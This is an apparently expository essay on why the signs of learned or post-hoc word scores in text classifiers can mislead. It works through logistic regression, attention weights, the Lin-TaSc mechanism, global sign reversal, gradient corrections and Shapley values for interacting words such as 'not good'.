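# Why the signs of learned word scores in text classifiers can mislead

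## How text classifiers score words and when a sign can be trusted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters separate spam from ordinary email, sentiment classifiers separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and other classifiers guess a document's language or author. Some classifiers learn a number for each word in their vocabulary. Other methods assign a number to each word of a text after the classifier has made its prediction. Both kinds of number are word scores. When there are two classes, one of them labelled positive, most people take a plus sign to mean that the word supports the positive class, a minus sign to mean that it opposes it, and a larger magnitude to mean stronger support or opposition.

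For the simplest classifiers, a short algebraic proof shows that the sign of a word's score can be trusted. For others, trusting the sign depends on several assumptions, any one of which can fail on its own, and a reader who sees only a list of coloured words cannot tell when one has. The question still matters for models much larger than the classifiers that first raised it. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists feature attribution, which traces a prediction back to particular parts of the input, among the main ways of analysing large language models.

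### Logistic regression on word counts

The ordinary reading fits logistic regression best. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it in their textbook, the method learns one weight for every feature of the input, plus one extra number called the bias. If the features are word counts, the model has one weight per vocabulary word. To classify a text, it multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results and adds the bias:

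class margin = bias + sum over words of (weight × count)

The class margin can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), turns it into p, the probability of the positive class. The margin is therefore the log odds of that class, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). When the margin is above zero, the probability is above one half and the classifier labels the text positive.

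Suppose a classifier has a vocabulary of three words, with weights of +2.0 for "great", −1.5 for "boring" and +0.2 for "plot", and a bias of 0.5. A review contains "great" once, "boring" twice and "plot" once. Its margin is 0.5 + 2.0 − 3.0 + 0.2 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43, so the classifier labels it negative. Removing one "boring" raises the margin to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. The margin rises by 1.5 because each occurrence of "boring" adds its weight of −1.5.

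Jurafsky and Martin give the usual interpretation, that a positive weight is evidence that the text belongs in the positive class and a negative weight is evidence against it. In a sentiment task, we would therefore expect "awesome" to have a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one.

### A neural classifier with attention

Logistic regression on counts ignores word order and context. Neural classifiers can use both, and the type most relevant here has an attention mechanism. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe its general form. An embedding, which is a table of learned vectors, supplies one vector for each word of the text. An encoder then turns this sequence into a sequence of hidden vectors, still one per word. In most of their experiments, the encoder was a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so the hidden vector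 for "great" also carries some information about a "not" two words earlier. They also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own.

The attention step sets how much each hidden vector counts. A small learned function gives every hidden vector a raw number. The model takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are the attention weights. In defining them, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) stresses that they are never negative and sum to one over the text. The model multiplies each hidden vector by its attention weight and adds the products into a single vector for the whole text. The output layer computes the prediction from that vector.

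When the output layer is linear, the class margin again breaks up into a sum over words:

class margin = bias + sum over words of (attention weight × value)

A word's value here is the dot product of its hidden vector with the output layer's weights. If there are two outputs, we use the positive class's weights minus the negative class's. The table shows an invented three-word text, with the bias set to zero.

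| Word | Attention weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| boring | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| plot | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |

The margin is −0.1, so the classifier labels the text negative. A display of the attention weights alone would shade "great" most heavily, although "boring" has the largest product and makes the margin negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the sign of each product comes entirely from the value, which such displays leave out.

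### Three different numbers, one name

"Word score" can therefore mean three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

Training fixes a classifier's learned parameters, which then stay the same in every text. The weights of logistic regression are one example. Another is the set of numbers that Lin-TaSc learns, one for each vocabulary word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) proposed this mechanism, which multiplies a word's embedding by its number and uses the sum of the resulting vector's entries to rescale the word's attention weight.

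An attention weight also comes from inside the classifier, but the model recalculates it for each text. The same word can get a weight of 0.5 in one review and 0.02 in the next.

A score computed after training comes from a separate procedure that takes a finished classifier and one text and gives each word in the text a number. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls such explanations post-hoc, as opposed to built-in. The procedure may delete words and observe the output, follow the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or average over many partial texts, as Shapley values do. These scores usually have signs, and readers are usually told to interpret them in the ordinary way. Christoph Molnar's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains that a positive Shapley value means the token's presence raised the log probability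 of the output, and a negative one means it lowered it. Readers can easily miss Molnar's added condition that the comparison is always with some baseline, such as the text with the word deleted.

These scores can be checked against two other quantities. A word's contribution is its term in the class margin when the margin is written as a sum over words, like the products in the table. A word's removal effect is the margin of the full text minus the margin after deleting the word, so it is positive if the word pushed towards the positive class.

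In an attention classifier, a word's contribution can differ from its removal effect. The contribution of "boring" in the table is −1.2. Deleting the word shifts its share of 0.4 to the two remaining words, because the attention weights must still sum to one. The weight of "great" rises to 0.83 and that of "plot" to 0.17. If the encoder handles each word on its own, nothing else changes, so the new margin is about +1.83 and the removal effect of "boring" is about −1.93. This has the same sign as the contribution but is larger in size. Serrano and Smith redistribute the shares this way in their own deletion tests because, they argue, the text's vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

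A score's sign can be checked directly against the removal effect. Lyu and colleagues describe a requirement called polarity consistency, under which removing a word with a positive score for a label should lower the model's confidence in that label. A sign violation occurs when the score and the removal effect have different signs. They consider the check valid but caution that deleting words can leave nonsense, which may itself lower the model's confidence.

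### Faithful and plausible explanations

A score can look right and still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Lyu and colleagues use two extremes to illustrate the gap between faithful and plausible explanations. A printout of every parameter in the model would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues also describe how Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. Anyone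 who checked the attention weights for bias would have found no sign of it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could see a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and take that explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because people do not know how the model reached it. If they did, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to do well with it, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

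Scores inside the model, such as learned weights and attention weights, seem faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their warning applies especially to signs, because a number can contribute to every prediction a model makes without its sign meaning what a reader supposes. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find a counterexample. For signs, we can measure the degree of faithfulness by counting how often, over many words and texts, the sign of the score matches the sign of the removal effect.

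The best-known dispute over faithfulness in this area was about attention weights. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that these weights agreed only weakly with the effect of leaving words out (an average rank correlation of 0.34 on film reviews), and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, and that whether this is good enough depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. Neither side was arguing about signs, and Jain and Wallace measured only the size of each word's effect, discarding its direction.

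### The ordinary reading as an argument

Behind the habit of reading plus as "for" and minus as "against" stands an argument with five premises.

1. A plus sign always points to the same class, whatever the word and whatever the text.
2. The effects of words add up, so that what one word does to the margin does not depend on which other words are present.
3. Adding a word does not rescale the effects of the words already there.
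4. The score reflects the word's own association with the class, and does not correct for other words.
5. The reader's idea of the word matches the way it is used in the data.

Some conclusions need only some of the five premises. The claim that a word pushed this model towards the positive class relies on premises 1 to 3. The claim that the word is evidence for the class in the world, so that texts containing it really do tend to be positive, also needs premise 4. Premise 5 matters when a reader finds a sign surprising, because the reader's expectation may be wrong.

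Premise 1 depends on which class is labeled "positive" and, more importantly, on what the score multiplies. In one of Jain and Wallace's tasks, the classifier sorted newsgroup posts into baseball, coded 0, and hockey, coded 1, so a positive score there would point to hockey. In another, the classifier looked for tweets that mention an adverse drug reaction, so a positive score for "headache" would point to a tweet that mentions one. Multiplying a score by a count can't reverse its sign, because counts are never negative. But if the score multiplies something that can be negative, a positive score can point to either class.

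According to Jacovi and Goldberg, every heat map used as an explanation relies on an assumption similar to premise 2. They call it the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse this assumption, and it fails when a word is negated. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a handwritten rule that counts "love" as positive unless "don't" comes before it. Under this rule, the effect of "love" on the result depends on the word before it.

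Premise 3 is a special case of premise 2. It is listed separately because it can fail even when no word changes the meaning of another. Attention weights must sum to one, so adding a word reduces the total weight on the others, even if the encoder processes each word in isolation.

Logistic regression on word counts satisfies all three. Suppose that a text contains some word k, with weight w. Deleting one occurrence lowers the count of k by one and leaves every other count as it was. The bias and all the other terms cancel when one subtracts the new margin from the old, and what remains is

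removal effect of one occurrence of k = w

The result does not depend on the rest of the text. A positive w raises the log odds of the same class in every text, which is premise 1. No term of the sum involves two words at once, which is premise 2, and no total has to stay fixed as the text grows, which is premise 3. Sign violations are therefore impossible in such a model, in probabilities as well as log odds. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same word may move the probability a lot in one text and hardly at all in another, but always in the same direction.

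The proof covers little beyond plain word counts. Standardising the counts, which means subtracting each word's average and dividing by its standard deviation, does not change the sign of the removal effect, because a standard deviation is positive. With other features, however, premise 2 can fail to hold exactly. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example scores a film review with six features, including the number of words from a list of positive terms (weight 2.5) and the logarithm of the review's length (weight 0.7). The review has 66 words and punctuation marks, and the model gives it a margin of 0.833 and a probability of 0.70. Deleting "great" lowers the margin by 2.5 for the lost positive word and by a further 0.01 because the review is now shorter. Deleting "couch", which is on no list, also lowers the margin by 0.01. Even a neutral word therefore pushes slightly towards the positive class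 in this model, and the push would be larger in a very short review, because adding one word raises the logarithm of the length more when the review is short.

Meeting the premises also limits what a model can represent. A model that only counts words has to give "love" the same effect after "don't" as anywhere else. Its signs are easy to trust because it cannot represent how one word changes the effect of another. Designers can fix this by adding features for pairs of words, but then the weight of "love" alone no longer determines how deleting "love" changes the score.

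Logistic regression does not guarantee premise 4. Training sets all the weights together, so each weight depends on which other words the model can use. Jurafsky and Martin count this as a strength because the method can test whether a feature is associated with an outcome "above and beyond the effect of other features". This is useful to a researcher who wants to hold a film's genre constant while studying its reviews. But the association that remains after accounting for other features can differ in sign from the word's overall association with positive texts. The textbook phrase "providing evidence" obscures this difference. The algebra shows which way the word pushes the model, not how reviews with and without the word compare. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that a feature that occurs in only one class of the training data will get a very high weight, even if the pattern is accidental.

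According to Lyu and colleagues, an explanation can look implausible either because the model does not reason as people do or because the explanation is unfaithful. Their example is a sentiment classifier whose explanation points to "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". The model may really be relying on "the" and "a" because of a quirk in the dataset, or it may be using "awesome" and "great" while the explanation fails to show it. When a sign looks wrong, the reader's expectation may also be mistaken. "Terrifying" sounds like a complaint, but in reviews of horror films it is often praise, so a plus sign on it could be faithful to the model and true of the data while still looking like a mistake.

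## The learned scores whose signs contradicted the classes

Lin-TaSc learns one number for each vocabulary word, as logistic regression on word counts does, so a reader will naturally assume that the number's sign shows which class the word indicates. Chrysostomou (2022) examined this assumption in *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sheffield. The words with the largest numbers made sense for the task, but a positive number did not reliably indicate the positive class, nor a negative number the negative class. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, which Chrysostomou wrote with Nikolaos Aletras, the thesis supervisor, had reported the same observation a year earlier.

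The model's formula alone can produce signs that contradict the classes, even if no word affects any other, because the learned number multiplies two quantities that can be negative. Premise 1, that a plus sign always points to the same class, can therefore fail. The only explanation offered both times was a guess that the classifier had learned complicated relationships between words and classes. Such relationships may also contribute.

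### How Lin-TaSc scores a word

Chrysostomou designed the mechanism because a word's attention weight depends partly on the words near it, a problem that is worst with recurrent encoders. In a restaurant review that calls the food "amazing" and then praises the service, for example, the words about the service can affect the weight on "amazing". The mechanism is meant to balance this with a score that belongs to the word alone, like the single weight per word in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

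Lin-TaSc starts from a list of numbers called u, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The list has 12,147 entries for a set of IMDB film reviews and 6,716 for a set of tweets about medicines. The entries start at random values, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the classifier. Each training step changes only the entries for words in the texts it has just processed.

To score a word, the model looks up its u and multiplies every element of the word's embedding e by that number. It then adds up the elements of the scaled embedding u·e. Since u is a common factor, the result is

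s = u × (sum of the elements of e)

Suppose a word has u = 3 and an embedding with three elements, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.1. The scaled embedding is 1.2, −2.1 and 0.3, so s = −0.6. The learned number u is positive, but the score s that the model uses is negative because the embedding's elements sum to −0.2.

The encoder and the attention step, meanwhile, work as usual from the original embeddings and do not use u. Their hidden vectors h and attention weights α meet the scores s only when the model builds the vector for the whole text:

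c = sum over words of (h × α × s)

A linear output layer then computes one number per class from c. The softmax function, which also produces the attention weights, converts these numbers to probabilities.

Real embeddings in these experiments have 300 elements. Chrysostomou took them from collections of vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of general text (GloVe for the film reviews, FastText for the tweets) and kept them fixed, so the classifier cannot change the sum of the elements in a word's embedding.

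In early experiments, Chrysostomou tried the simpler option of setting s equal to u, as well as taking the mean or the maximum of the scaled embedding's elements. All three gave lower results than the sum. The thesis does not discuss how this choice affects signs. Setting s equal to u would have removed one factor that could reverse a word's direction. The mean always has the same sign as the sum. The maximum would have made s positive for almost every word, whatever the sign of u, because an embedding with both positive and negative elements still has both after multiplication by any nonzero number.

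Lin-TaSc has two larger variants. Feat-TaSc learns a vector for each word, the same length as its embedding, and sets s to the dot product of the two. For the film reviews, this adds about 3.6 million parameters instead of 12,147 and leaves no single learned number per word to list. Conv-TaSc keeps the single number u but passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional layer before adding up its elements, which uses 4,515 more parameters than Lin-TaSc. In all three, s depends only on the word, not its context, and can be positive or negative.

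The classifier that produced the odd signs had still learned its task. Chrysostomou measured accuracy by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. On the film reviews, in the configuration that produced the word list, macro F1 was 0.88 with Lin-TaSc and 0.89 without. On the tweets, Lin-TaSc raised macro F1 slightly with most encoders. Lin-TaSc also improved the results of attention-based explanations in most deletion tests.

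### "Withdrawal" and "sick"

To see what u had learned, Chrysostomou listed the five words with the highest scores and the five with the lowest in two trained classifiers. One used a recurrent encoder to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The other classified tweets by whether they reported an adverse drug reaction, with those that did as the positive class. Chrysostomou expected the words most relevant to the task to have the largest scores, as they would in a bag-of-words model.

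In the film reviews, "excellent", "waste" and "perfect" all had large scores, as expected. But in the tweets, the signs of some scores contradicted the classes. "Withdrawal" had a negative score, although Chrysostomou considered it relevant to the positive class. "Sick" had a positive score, although Chrysostomou classed it as a withdrawal symptom and so as relevant to the negative class. Chrysostomou speculates that this may be due to "complex non-linear relationships" between the words and the classes.

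Chrysostomou did not test the speculation, which could mean two different things. A network can respond non-linearly to each word separately, with no interaction between words, or the words can interact, so that one changes the effect of another, as "not" does with "good".

It is also unclear how surprising the signs are. The thesis doesn't report how many tweets with "withdrawal" or "sick" belong to each class, so the expected signs are based on what the words mean. The expectation looks reasonable for "withdrawal", since *Multi-Task Pharmacovigilance Mining from Social Media Posts* (2018) discusses a tweet about the antidepressant Effexor in which "withdrawals" counts as an adverse reaction.

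The expectation about "sick" is much less certain. If withdrawal is an adverse reaction, a symptom of withdrawal ought to be one too, and "this drug makes me sick" plainly reports a reaction. But people also take medicine because they are sick, so the word could indicate either class in a given dataset. In *Analysis of the effect of sentiment analysis on extracting adverse drug reactions*, a study of online posts about 81 drugs, two experts marked adverse reactions separately from indications (the complaints that a drug is meant to treat) and from beneficial effects. *Knowledge-augmented Graph Neural Networks with Concept-aware Attention for Adverse Drug Event Detection* (2023) warns that texts without an adverse reaction often describe disease symptoms that are easily mistaken for one.

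Even the counts would need careful reading, because adverse reactions are rare. In a similar set of tweets used in *Detecting Emerging Symptoms of COVID-19 using Context-based Twitter Embeddings* (2020), only 13% are labeled as reporting one. Suppose that "sick" occurred in 100 tweets and 30 of them reported a reaction. Most tweets with the word would be negative, but a tweet with the word would be more than twice as likely as an average one to report a reaction. These counts could be used to call the word either negative or positive, but a classifier that starts from the overall rate should treat it as evidence for the positive class.

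It is also unclear which model produced the drug words. Chrysostomou's text names a convolutional encoder, but the label under the word list names a GRU, a type of recurrent encoder. The 2021 paper has the same mismatch. The difference matters for any explanation that relies on context, because the two encoders use different amounts of it. The convolutional encoder in these experiments used windows of at most seven words, so a hidden vector could reflect up to three neighbours on either side. The GRU processes the entire tweet in both directions.

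Chrysostomou writes that the observations were similar for other encoders and datasets and for longer lists of words. This remark comes before the passage on signs, so it may refer only to the finding that relevant words get large scores. If it also covers the signs, they failed to match the classes in many models, not just two.

### The sign of a product

In an ordinary attention classifier, the class margin is the bias plus a sum of attention weights times values. Lin-TaSc multiplies each term by the word's score s:

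class margin = bias + sum over words of α × s × (w·h)

Here w·h is the word's value, with w standing for the positive class's output weights minus the negative class's. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call this quantity a polarity score. Written out in full, one word's term is

contribution = α × u × (embedding sum) × (w·h)

The attention weight α is never negative, but u, the embedding sum and w·h can each be positive or negative. The sign of the contribution is the product of their three signs, so it can't be determined from u alone.

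A word might have u = −2, an embedding sum of 0.5, an attention weight of 0.2 and w·h = −3. Its score s is then −2 × 0.5 = −1, and its contribution is 0.2 × (−1) × (−3) = +0.6. The word raises the margin, so it counts towards the positive class even though its learned number is negative. The table shows this word as "great" in an invented four-word text.

| Word | u | Embedding sum | s | α | w·h | Contribution |
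|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | −3 | +0.6 |
| superb | +2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 | +0.6 |
| dull | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | +1 | −0.3 |
| plot | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.02 |

With a bias of zero, the margin is 0.88 and the probability of the positive class is 0.71. "Great" and "superb" make the same contribution even though their values of u are opposite. "Great" has the same value of u as "dull", but their contributions have opposite signs. The classifier is working correctly and treats all three words as a person would.

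Training can easily produce such values. The rate at which the margin changes with a word's u is α × (embedding sum) × (w·h). For a word that occurs mostly in positive texts, training adjusts u to raise the margin. This means raising u if the embedding sum and w·h have the same sign, and lowering it if they have opposite signs, as they do for "great" in the table. In the second case, the more useful the word is, the further training lowers u. A large negative u on a favourable word can therefore be a sign that training has worked, which is impossible for a weight in logistic regression on counts.

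### Reversing every sign at once

Learned scores can have surprising signs because the signs of the whole list are reversed. If we negate every entry of u in a trained Lin-TaSc classifier, along with every output-layer weight for both classes, and leave the biases unchanged, the classifier makes exactly the same predictions.

The proof takes a few lines. The hidden vectors and attention weights do not depend on u or on the output layer, so they stay as they were. Each s is u times a constant, so each s changes sign, and the text vector c, which is a sum of terms h × α × s, becomes −c. For either class, write v for the old output weights and b for the bias. The old output was v·c + b. The new output is

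(−v)·(−c) + b = v·c + b

Both classes therefore get the same outputs and probabilities as before for every possible text. The bias has to keep its sign because u does not multiply it.

In the table, the reversal changes the u of "great" to +2 and its w·h to +3, but its contribution is still 0.2 × 1 × 3 = +0.6. "Dull" now also has u = +2. The two classifiers behave identically, yet a reader who interpreted the signs in the ordinary way would draw opposite conclusions from them about every word.

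Training does not favour either version, because both fit the data equally well. Chrysostomou also used weight decay, which penalises the squares of the parameters, so reversing their signs does not change the penalty. The starting values determine which version training produces. A training run that began from the reversed values of u and the output weights, with everything else equal, would mirror the original run at each step and end at the reversed classifier. If the starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, the two versions are equally likely. Chrysostomou states only that u starts at random values, so the odds may have been uneven in practice.

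Sun and Lu found a related dependence in ordinary attention classifiers, where a word's raw attention can have either sign before the softmax makes it non-negative. In their model, raw attention is the dot product of the word's hidden vector with a learned vector V, divided by a scaling constant. They worked out how gradient descent changes raw attention and found a term whose direction depends on the sign of V·W, where W is the vector of output weights. If V·W is positive, the term raises the raw attention of words from positive texts and lowers that of words from negative texts. If V·W is negative, it does the opposite. This term matters most when the scaling constant is very large, and words of the two classes then tend to end up with raw attention of opposite signs. Which class gets the positive sign again depends on the relative directions of two learned vectors, V and W.

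A complete reversal changes the sign of every word, so it can turn a list that matches the classes into one that is wrong throughout, but not into one that is right about some words and wrong about others. Both of Chrysostomou's drug words had the sign opposite to the one Chrysostomou expected, which is consistent with a complete reversal. However, there is disagreement about which class "sick" belongs to. If it belongs to the positive class, its plus sign is expected and only "withdrawal" has an unexpected sign, which a complete reversal cannot explain.

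### Why a list can be partly right

The sums of the embeddings' elements can produce a mixture of expected and unexpected signs. Nothing in the training of the embeddings connects these sums to sentiment or to drug reactions. Methods such as GloVe and FastText fit the dot products between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together would preserve every dot product but change the sums, often in sign. Two words of praise may well have sums of opposite sign. If w·h has the same sign for both words, they then need values of u with opposite signs to move the prediction in the same direction.

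The embedding sum also makes it misleading to compare words by the size of u. A word whose elements add up to 0.05 needs u = −20 to reach the score s that "great" reaches with u = −2. The words with the largest u do not necessarily have the largest effect, although weight decay discourages very large values.

Hidden vectors produce the same kind of mixture. Training depends on the product of s and w·h, and many combinations of the two can give the same product. The encoder may learn to give favourable words a positive w·h and unfavourable words a negative one. Then s only needs to set how strongly each word counts, and "excellent" and "waste" can both have a positive s. Or the encoder may give both words a positive w·h, so that the sign of s has to distinguish them. A trained model will probably do some of each, depending on the word. This fits Chrysostomou's film-review list quite well,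 where words with a large u mattered for sentiment but the sign of u did not separate the favourable words from the unfavourable ones.

Neither source of mixed signs requires words to influence one another. If an encoder processes each word by itself, a given word has the same hidden vector in every text, so u, the embedding sum and w·h are all constants for that word. Its contribution varies in size with the attention weight but always has the same sign. One could correct the list for such a model by printing the product of the three constants instead of u. Each word's sign would then show the direction of its contribution in every text, and the list would not change if all the signs were reversed, because u and w·h would change sign together.

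With a recurrent encoder, this repair is only approximate. The hidden vector of "sick" depends on the rest of the tweet, so w·h might be positive in one tweet and negative in another, in which case no single score for the word could have the right sign in every tweet. Chrysostomou's speculation may be correct here, but it only needs to explain what the embedding sums and the average hidden directions don't.

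Each training step changes u only for words in the texts used in that step, so a rare word gets few updates and may keep the random sign it started with. We cannot rule this out for "withdrawal" without knowing how often it occurs.

### Recovering the direction from the gradient

The missing direction is not hard to compute. Serrano and Smith ranked words by, among other things, the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, and Chrysostomou adopted the same measure. The gradient here is the rate at which the model's output changes when one attention weight changes and the others stay fixed. If the output in question is the class margin, the formula for the margin gives it directly:

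gradient of the margin with respect to α = s × (w·h)

Multiplying by the attention weight yields

α × gradient = α × s × (w·h)

which is precisely the word's contribution. For "great" in the table, the gradient is (−1) × (−3) = 3, and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The products for all the words add up to the margin minus the bias. The gradient contains the signs of u, the embedding sum and w·h, so it supplies the direction that u alone lacks. Reversing u and the output weights has no effect on it.

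The equality holds only for the margin. Serrano and Smith took the gradient of the predicted class's probability, which suited their aim of finding the words whose removal would change the decision. With two classes, this equals the gradient of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the positive class, and by −1 if the model predicts the negative class. For the text in the table, p is 0.71 and the product for "great" shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.12. If the bias changes from 0 to −2, the margin falls to −1.12 and the classifier predicts the negative class. The contribution of "great" is still +0.6, but the product based on the predicted class's probability is about −0.11. A plus sign in that version means support for whichever class the model chose, which can differ between texts.

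This doesn't change how the words within one text rank by support for the predicted class. But it matters when someone colours words green and red to compare several texts, or averages a word's scores over a dataset. Taking the gradient of the margin avoids the problem.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, reached a similar result for a different architecture, a simplified single-layer transformer. They derived formulas for two kinds of explanation computed after training. One uses the gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding. The other, LIME, removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. Both formulas contain the attention weight multiplied by the output layer's response to the word, along with other terms. If that response is zero, even a word with a large attention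 weight has no influence through that term.

They illustrate the difference between these explanations and bare attention weights with a sentiment classifier applied to a short text that contains "questionable" and "popular". All the methods scored "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding marked it as negative. "Popular" ranked first by both the average and the maximum of the attention weights.

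LIME can give a word a score whose sign differs from that of the word's attention times its response. In Lopardo and colleagues' formula, the score of a word that occurs once is approximately 1.5 times the difference between this product and the same product for the placeholder that replaces the word. A word with a product of +0.2 would thus get a score of about −0.15 if the placeholder's product were +0.3. The proof covers one layer and long texts, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that errors may build up in deeper networks. The proof does not cover Lin-TaSc, although the reason for preferring the product to the bare weight is the same.

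Older types of attention classifier are still in use. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes one for Steam game reviews and lists better interpretability as a benefit of the attention step. The classifier's output layer is linear, so the same product, with s equal to 1, would add a direction to each highlighted word with very little extra computation.

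For Lin-TaSc, the product gives a separate number for each occurrence of a word, so getting one number per vocabulary word requires averaging. The average is a fair summary if the occurrences mostly agree in sign, but if they disagree, it hides that the word moves the prediction in different directions in different texts.

### Separating the possible causes

Comparing the signs of u in a context-free model with those in a recurrent one would show how much of the problem comes from context. Chrysostomou's experiments already include most of what this test needs. The five encoders included a multi-layer perceptron, a simple network that turns each embedding into a hidden vector without using the other words, and two recurrent encoders, an LSTM and a GRU, which used the same datasets. Serrano and Smith also trained some of their models without an encoder that adds context.

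The comparison should use words that occur often enough for their class to be clear. For each word, one would calculate from the training texts whether it is more common in the positive or the negative class, adjusting for class size. One would then train each model several times from different random starting values and compare the class where each word is more common with the sign of u, the sign of u after flipping every sign in the list if that improves the match, the sign of s, and the sign of the average contribution. The results would differ depending on the cause.

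| Cause | Context-free encoder | Recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the whole list | u matches the classes in some runs and is wrong throughout in others | The same |
| Embedding sums and hidden directions | u is right for some words and wrong for others; each word's contribution keeps one sign in all texts | A similar mixture in u; most contributions keep one sign |
| Interaction between words | Cannot change the sign of a contribution | The same word's contribution changes sign from text to text |

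The embedding sums are known before training starts, so their share of the sign contradictions is easy to isolate. If s matches the classes much better than u does, the embedding sums caused the contradictions. If the match improves only with the contributions, the hidden directions caused them.

Suppose that, in the context-free model, the sign of u agreed with the class counts for about half of the words, while the sign of the contribution agreed for nearly all of them. The odd signs in that model would then need no further explanation. Any remaining mismatches could occur because premise 4 fails and a word's contribution corrects for other words.

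For the recurrent model, the important number is the share of words whose contributions change sign between texts, weighted by how often they do. If "withdrawal" contributed positively in nearly every tweet despite its negative u, its sign would depend little on context. But if it contributed positively in "withdrawal from this drug is awful" and negatively in a tweet about withdrawal from a bank account, there would be an effect of context that the speculated complex relationships might explain.

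## How words that interact reverse each other's signs

The learned numbers in Lin-TaSc can have misleading signs even if no word affects any other. In most neural classifiers, words do affect one another, which causes a separate problem. "Good" raises the margin in "a good film" and may lower it in "not good". The words' effects are then no longer additive, so premise 2 fails, and explanation methods can disagree about whether "good" should get a plus or a minus even when their arithmetic is correct.

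### Four margins for "not good"

Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives these margins to the phrase "not good" and its parts.

| Words present | Margin |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not | −0.5 |
| not good | −1.5 |

"Not" is slightly unfavourable by itself, perhaps because it is more common in complaints than in praise. If the effects added up, the margin of the phrase would be 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. It is actually −1.5, which is 3 lower. This gap is the interaction between the two words:

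interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither) = −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3

Here f is the class margin, "not" is the first word and "good" is the second. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) treats the same expression as a discrete second derivative. The expression is zero if adding one word changes the margin by the same amount whether or not the other word is present, as it always does in logistic regression on word counts.

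"Good" adds 2 to the margin when it stands alone. Deleting it from "not good" leaves "not" and raises the margin from −1.5 to −0.5, so its removal effect in the phrase is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1. The interaction is the difference between these two effects.

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over the two possible orders of adding the words. Adding "good" raises the output by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +0.5. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and by 3.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2. The two values sum to −1.5, the full change from the empty text to the phrase.

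The +0.5 is a sign violation by the definition used so far, because deleting "good" moves the margin in the opposite direction from what the score implies. The calculation is correct, and the mismatch arises because the Shapley value gives half its weight to a hypothetical text in which "good" appears without "not".

We can work out when this happens. Call a word's effect alone a, and its interaction with the other word I. The removal effect is then a + I, and the Shapley value is a + I/2. If I and a have opposite signs, the outcome depends on their sizes:

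- If I is smaller than a, both measures keep the sign that the word has alone.
- If I is between one and two times as large as a, the removal effect changes sign but the Shapley value does not.
- If I is more than twice as large as a, both change sign, so they agree with each other again.

Sign violations therefore come from interactions of middling strength. "Good" has a = 2 and I = −3, which falls in that range.

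### Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME

Other methods can be compared by writing the four margins as one formula. Let g be 1 if "good" is present and 0 if not, and let n do the same for "not". Then

F = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn

A logistic regression with an extra feature for the pair has the same margin. In that model, "good" has a weight of +2, but its removal effect in "not good" is −1.

The gradient with respect to g is 2 − 3n. In the full phrase n is 1, so "good" gets −1. This equals the removal effect because F is a straight line in g when n is fixed. A real network's gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, which may not match the effect of removing the word.

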